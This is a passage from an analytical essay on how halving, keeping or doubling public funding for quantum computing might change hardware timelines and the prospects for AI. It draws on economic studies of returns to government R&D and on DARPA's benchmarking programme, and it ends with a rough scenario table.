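Google's below-threshold result took far more money and time. In 2014 John Martinis's group at the University of California, Santa Barbara, built superconducting gates accurate enough for error correction in principle. Their paper acknowledges funding from IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, through the Army Research Office. Google hired the group that year and financed most of what followed, but it took another ten years to produce a logical qubit that clearly improved with code distance. Quantinuum's machines have a similar history. In 2002 physicists linked to NIST proposed the basic design, in which ions move between zones on a chip, and the industrial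 company Honeywell later paid to turn it into a product.

According to Time, steady funding from the National Security Agency and the Defense Department kept the field going after Shor's discovery, and large technology companies invested heavily only in the last decade. These histories don't show what would have happened without that money. But Google took ten years to get from good gates to a good logical qubit, which suggests a limit on how much even a rich sponsor can speed up the hardware.

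### What economists have measured

Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, give the most ambitious estimate of the benefits of public research. They looked at large changes in the research budgets of five American agencies since the Second World War, excluded those that Congress made in response to the economy, and tracked productivity after the rest. When the stock of government research grew by 1%, business productivity eventually rose by about 0.2%, partly through indirect effects such as more spending on schools and roads.

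They estimate that 1% more civilian research capital directly raises output by about 0.06%. Civilian research capital averages 3.9% of GDP, so in a $100 economy, a 1% increase is 3.9 cents and adds about 6 cents of output a year. That is a return of about 150%, within their range of 140% to 210%. Clancy notes in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* that this method could overstate the effect of the spending, because governments may spend more on research just when a technology looks promising. A separate study of individual firms by Arnaud Dyèvre, which Clancy discusses, also found substantial gains.

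The gains became clear only after 8 to 15 years. If quantum research followed the same pattern, extra funding in 2027 would show up in productivity between 2035 and 2042. The funding increases also went mostly to NASA and then to medical research, which served established industries. Quantum computing has hardly any products, so it can't raise productivity yet, and a 150% return is a poor forecast for it. The increases in doctorates, researchers and technical publications are probably a better guide.

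Much American quantum funding comes from defence and intelligence agencies. Fieldhouse and Mertens found little sign that research funded by these agencies brings lasting productivity gains, though they warn that the gains may take longer to appear. The finding also may not apply to quantum research, because most defence research is product development, whereas the early quantum grants paid for basic physics.

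Public money could also attract private money. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (2025), Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen used changes in defence budgets to study industries in many rich countries and firms in France. When government-funded research in an industry rose by 10%, privately funded research rose by 5% to 6%. In an industry where the government spends $1 billion and companies spend $4 billion, an extra $100 million from the government would bring in $200 million to $240 million from companies. Fieldhouse and Mertens also found that private research rose slightly after civilian budgets did.

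Some of the extra money would go to higher salaries instead of more research. *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee, 1998) found that American research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, especially for physicists and aeronautical engineers, because the number of scientists can't grow quickly. Standard estimates of what the spending achieves could therefore be 30% to 50% too high. The higher pay also makes research more expensive for companies that get no public money. Quantum computing needs these scarce physicists. If doubling its budget raised salaries and prices by 20%, the larger budget would buy only 67% more research.

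A sudden increase can also do damage when it ends. The budget of the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, grew by about 15% a year between 1998 and 2003, doubling in total, and then stayed almost flat before adjusting for inflation. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, found that the boom and the slowdown caused serious problems for researchers' careers. When the number of grants fell, scientists submitted more applications, which overloaded the reviewers. Freeman and Van Reenen recommend raising budgets smoothly towards a chosen share of GDP, and favouring younger researchers over equally good older ones, who have less time left to use what they learn.

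Steady funding might also buy less progress each year. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) disputes the general conclusion that ideas are getting harder to find. It found that American companies' patents per unit of research rose over 45 years, and that the link between a company's patents and its productivity growth stayed fairly steady. The part of companies' growth that patents don't account for declined. The dispute remains open because a patent doesn't always represent a good idea.

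### Grants, benchmarks, shares and loans

Some of the best evidence supports small early grants. In *Financing Innovation*, Howell (2017) used the US Energy Department's rankings of companies that applied for grants to compare winners with similar losers. A first grant of $150,000 raised a company's chance of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19%, and it also led to more patents and revenue. The effect was larger for companies short of money. Howell reports in NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy* that the second grant, of about $1 million, had almost no measurable effect. Almost 40% of the first-round winners never applied for it, and those that did seem to have been the weaker companies.

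Most of the companies in the Commerce Department's 2026 package are very different from Howell's typical winner. Several had already raised hundreds of millions of dollars when the department offered them $100 million each. The awards could still change what these companies work on, for instance by paying for a shared factory that none would build alone, but they are less likely to determine whether the work happens.

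DARPA's benchmarking programme pays companies more as their plans survive more scrutiny. It pays up to $1 million for a plausible concept, up to $15 million for a detailed plan that identifies the main risks, and then up to $300 million while a government team checks whether the machine can be built and works. Six companies have reached the last stage, so that stage could cost up to $1.8 billion. The programme's managing director, Micah Stoutimore, described it as "moving from plans to proof" (Stanciuc, 2026, *DARPA picks 4 more teams to prove a useful quantum computer*).

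DARPA thinks it more likely than not that at least one company will be able to build an industrially useful quantum computer by 2033. It has no quota of winners and accepts that every company might fail, so the programme can produce a negative result. The programme also limits losses, because a bad concept costs at most $1 million before the first decision.

Government shareholdings give taxpayers part of any profit but don't involve testing a machine. The American government now owns part of some companies that DARPA is assessing, which gives it a financial reason to hope they pass, although a different department holds the shares. The government can also offer loans. Newsroom America lists a $150 million conditional loan commitment to PsiQuantum from the Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself. A company can repay a loan for a factory from sales, but a theorist who spends five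 years showing that an idea doesn't work would have no sales to repay a loan from.

Milestones don't suit that theorist either, because nobody can schedule a discovery. A prize helps only people who can support themselves until they win it. Open-ended grants fit this work best, but a funder can't easily tell slow work from work that is making no progress. The Google team suggests rewarding well-documented negative results, which would at least stop others from repeating the same attempts.

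### Inflated promises and funding collapses

Past funding collapses in AI followed promises that researchers couldn't keep. American agencies spent about $20 million on machine translation, but most of the funding ended after an official committee, ALPAC, concluded in 1966 that it was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. In Britain, a critical report by James Lighthill in 1973 led the government to end support for AI research at all but a few universities. In the late 1980s, companies found that expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules, were hard to maintain, and the market for the specialized computers that ran them collapsed.

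Neural network research survived on small amounts of money. In 2004 CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, began funding a group led by Geoffrey Hinton when most of the field had lost interest. The network that revived interest in 2012 ran on two graphics cards made for video games, an industry that had grown without AI researchers. Quantum computing has no such industry to supply its hardware, so a collapse in its funding would directly set back hardware development.

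In *Policy considerations at the intersection of Quantum Technology and Artificial Intelligence*, Mohan warns that funding could collapse in a "quantum winter" if investors back showy projects that disappoint and then stop paying for basic research as well. But the same policy brief, written at the Montreal AI institute Mila, says it is "widely acknowledged" that advanced quantum devices could significantly accelerate AI. The evidence for that is far weaker than "widely acknowledged" suggests, and such claims could lead to the disappointment Mohan warns about.

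Budget cuts can also come for reasons unrelated to quantum computing. ITIF (2025), an American think tank, notes that federal research spending fell by 60% as a share of GDP during the last three major rounds of deficit reduction. *Cutting the Innovation Engine* examined sudden cuts to particular fields at American universities, looking for ones unrelated to a field's prospects. Fieldhouse and Mertens summarise its finding that researchers published less and founded fewer high-tech companies after such cuts.

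### Joint research, separate budgets or more GPUs

Mohan wants governments to fund joint projects between AI and quantum researchers, with grants lasting 5 to 10 years and cheaper access to quantum hardware for AI researchers. Few people know both fields, Mohan argues, which is probably true, and the shortage is cheap to fix. Mohan also recommends task forces that would start from needs in health, energy and finance and look for ways to meet them. Google's team thinks starting from the problem rarely works, and would instead start from an algorithm with a known advantage and look for a problem that fits it.

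Gartner recommends separate budgets for generative AI and quantum AI. Its analysts say generative AI pays off within 12 to 18 months, while quantum AI has never produced measurable value in everyday business use. A combined budget would make it hard to hold either side accountable. Gartner tells companies to run quantum-inspired methods on the GPUs they already have and, before each quantum pilot, to agree on a classical method to beat and the conditions for stopping.

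Mohan and Gartner disagree less than they seem to, because Mohan is mainly advising governments and Gartner is advising companies. A government can afford to fund ideas that may take ten years or fail, but a bank that wants a better chatbot next year has no reason to pay for quantum research. Gartner's stopping rules would also improve Mohan's joint projects, since so many apparent quantum advantages in machine learning have disappeared once someone tried a better classical method.

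Spending the money on conventional chips would bring more compute sooner, but the May package would buy too few of them to make a noticeable difference. Funding quantum computing instead therefore sets AI back very little, though that doesn't mean the funding helps AI.

### If AI does the theory

AI systems have already proved a major theorem about quantum speedups and found another result on linear algebra, so theory may become much cheaper. That wouldn't save much money, because hardware is already the main cost. A hundred theorists at $300,000 each would cost $30 million a year, or 1.5% of the May package.

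An AI system would speed up research on quantum algorithms because it can try many more ideas than a hundred people can, and a proof checker such as Lean can confirm a theorem without a quantum computer. The AI could also show that some hoped-for speedups are impossible, which would save years of work on them. A method that works in practice but has no proof still can't be confirmed until there is hardware to test it on.

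How much this helps depends partly on whether Bloom or Fort is right. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out that if ideas are getting harder to find, a huge number of AI researchers is just what the economy needs. If the shortage lies elsewhere, they will help less. In quantum computing, AI could remove the shortage of people looking for algorithms, though it can't find algorithms that don't exist. The bottleneck would then be factories, refrigerators and test cycles.

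### Funding halved, steady and doubled

A rough model of how far funding might move the dates starts at the beginning of 2027 and assumes that IBM's roadmap reflects steady funding. It also assumes that half of the remaining time depends on resources and that the other half, for test cycles and training, does not. Doubling the budget buys 67% more resources, as in the earlier example with higher salaries. A machine due in seven years would then take about 5.6 years with doubled funding (3.5 + 3.5/1.67) and 10.5 years with halved funding (3.5 + 3.5/0.5).

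The chance of finding an algorithm is a pure guess, based on the assumptions that a useful quantum algorithm for AI exists, that researchers now have a 2% chance of finding it each year, and that this chance rises in proportion to the work they do.

| | Halved | Steady | Doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 logical qubits, 100 million operations | Mid-2031 | End of 2029 | Mid-2029 |
| 2,000 logical qubits, a billion operations | Mid-2037 | End of 2033 | Mid-2032 |
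| A material found by quantum simulation reaches data centres | 2043 or 2044 | About 2040 | 2038 or 2039 |
| Chance of finding a useful AI algorithm by the end of 2031 | 5% | 10% | 16% |
| A quantum computer trains a large language model | No date | No date | No date |

Halving the funding would delay the larger machine by three and a half years, while doubling it would save less than a year and a half. Even unlimited funding would bring the machine forward only to mid-2030. If money can speed up more than half of the work, these differences grow, but the last row of the table stays the same. A cut in government funding alone would also have less effect than the table indicates, because companies like IBM pay for much of their own hardware.

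None of the scenarios changes the AI forecasts for the next few years, which depend on conventional chips, electricity and better algorithms. None leads to a quantum computer by the end of 2031 that could use a known quantum algorithm to do a task AI developers care about faster than GPUs can.

The fourth row could change without the others. If the earlier rough guess is right and quantum machine learning receives about $200 million a year worldwide, a government could double that funding for less than a tenth of Nvidia's average monthly net profit in its latest reported quarter.
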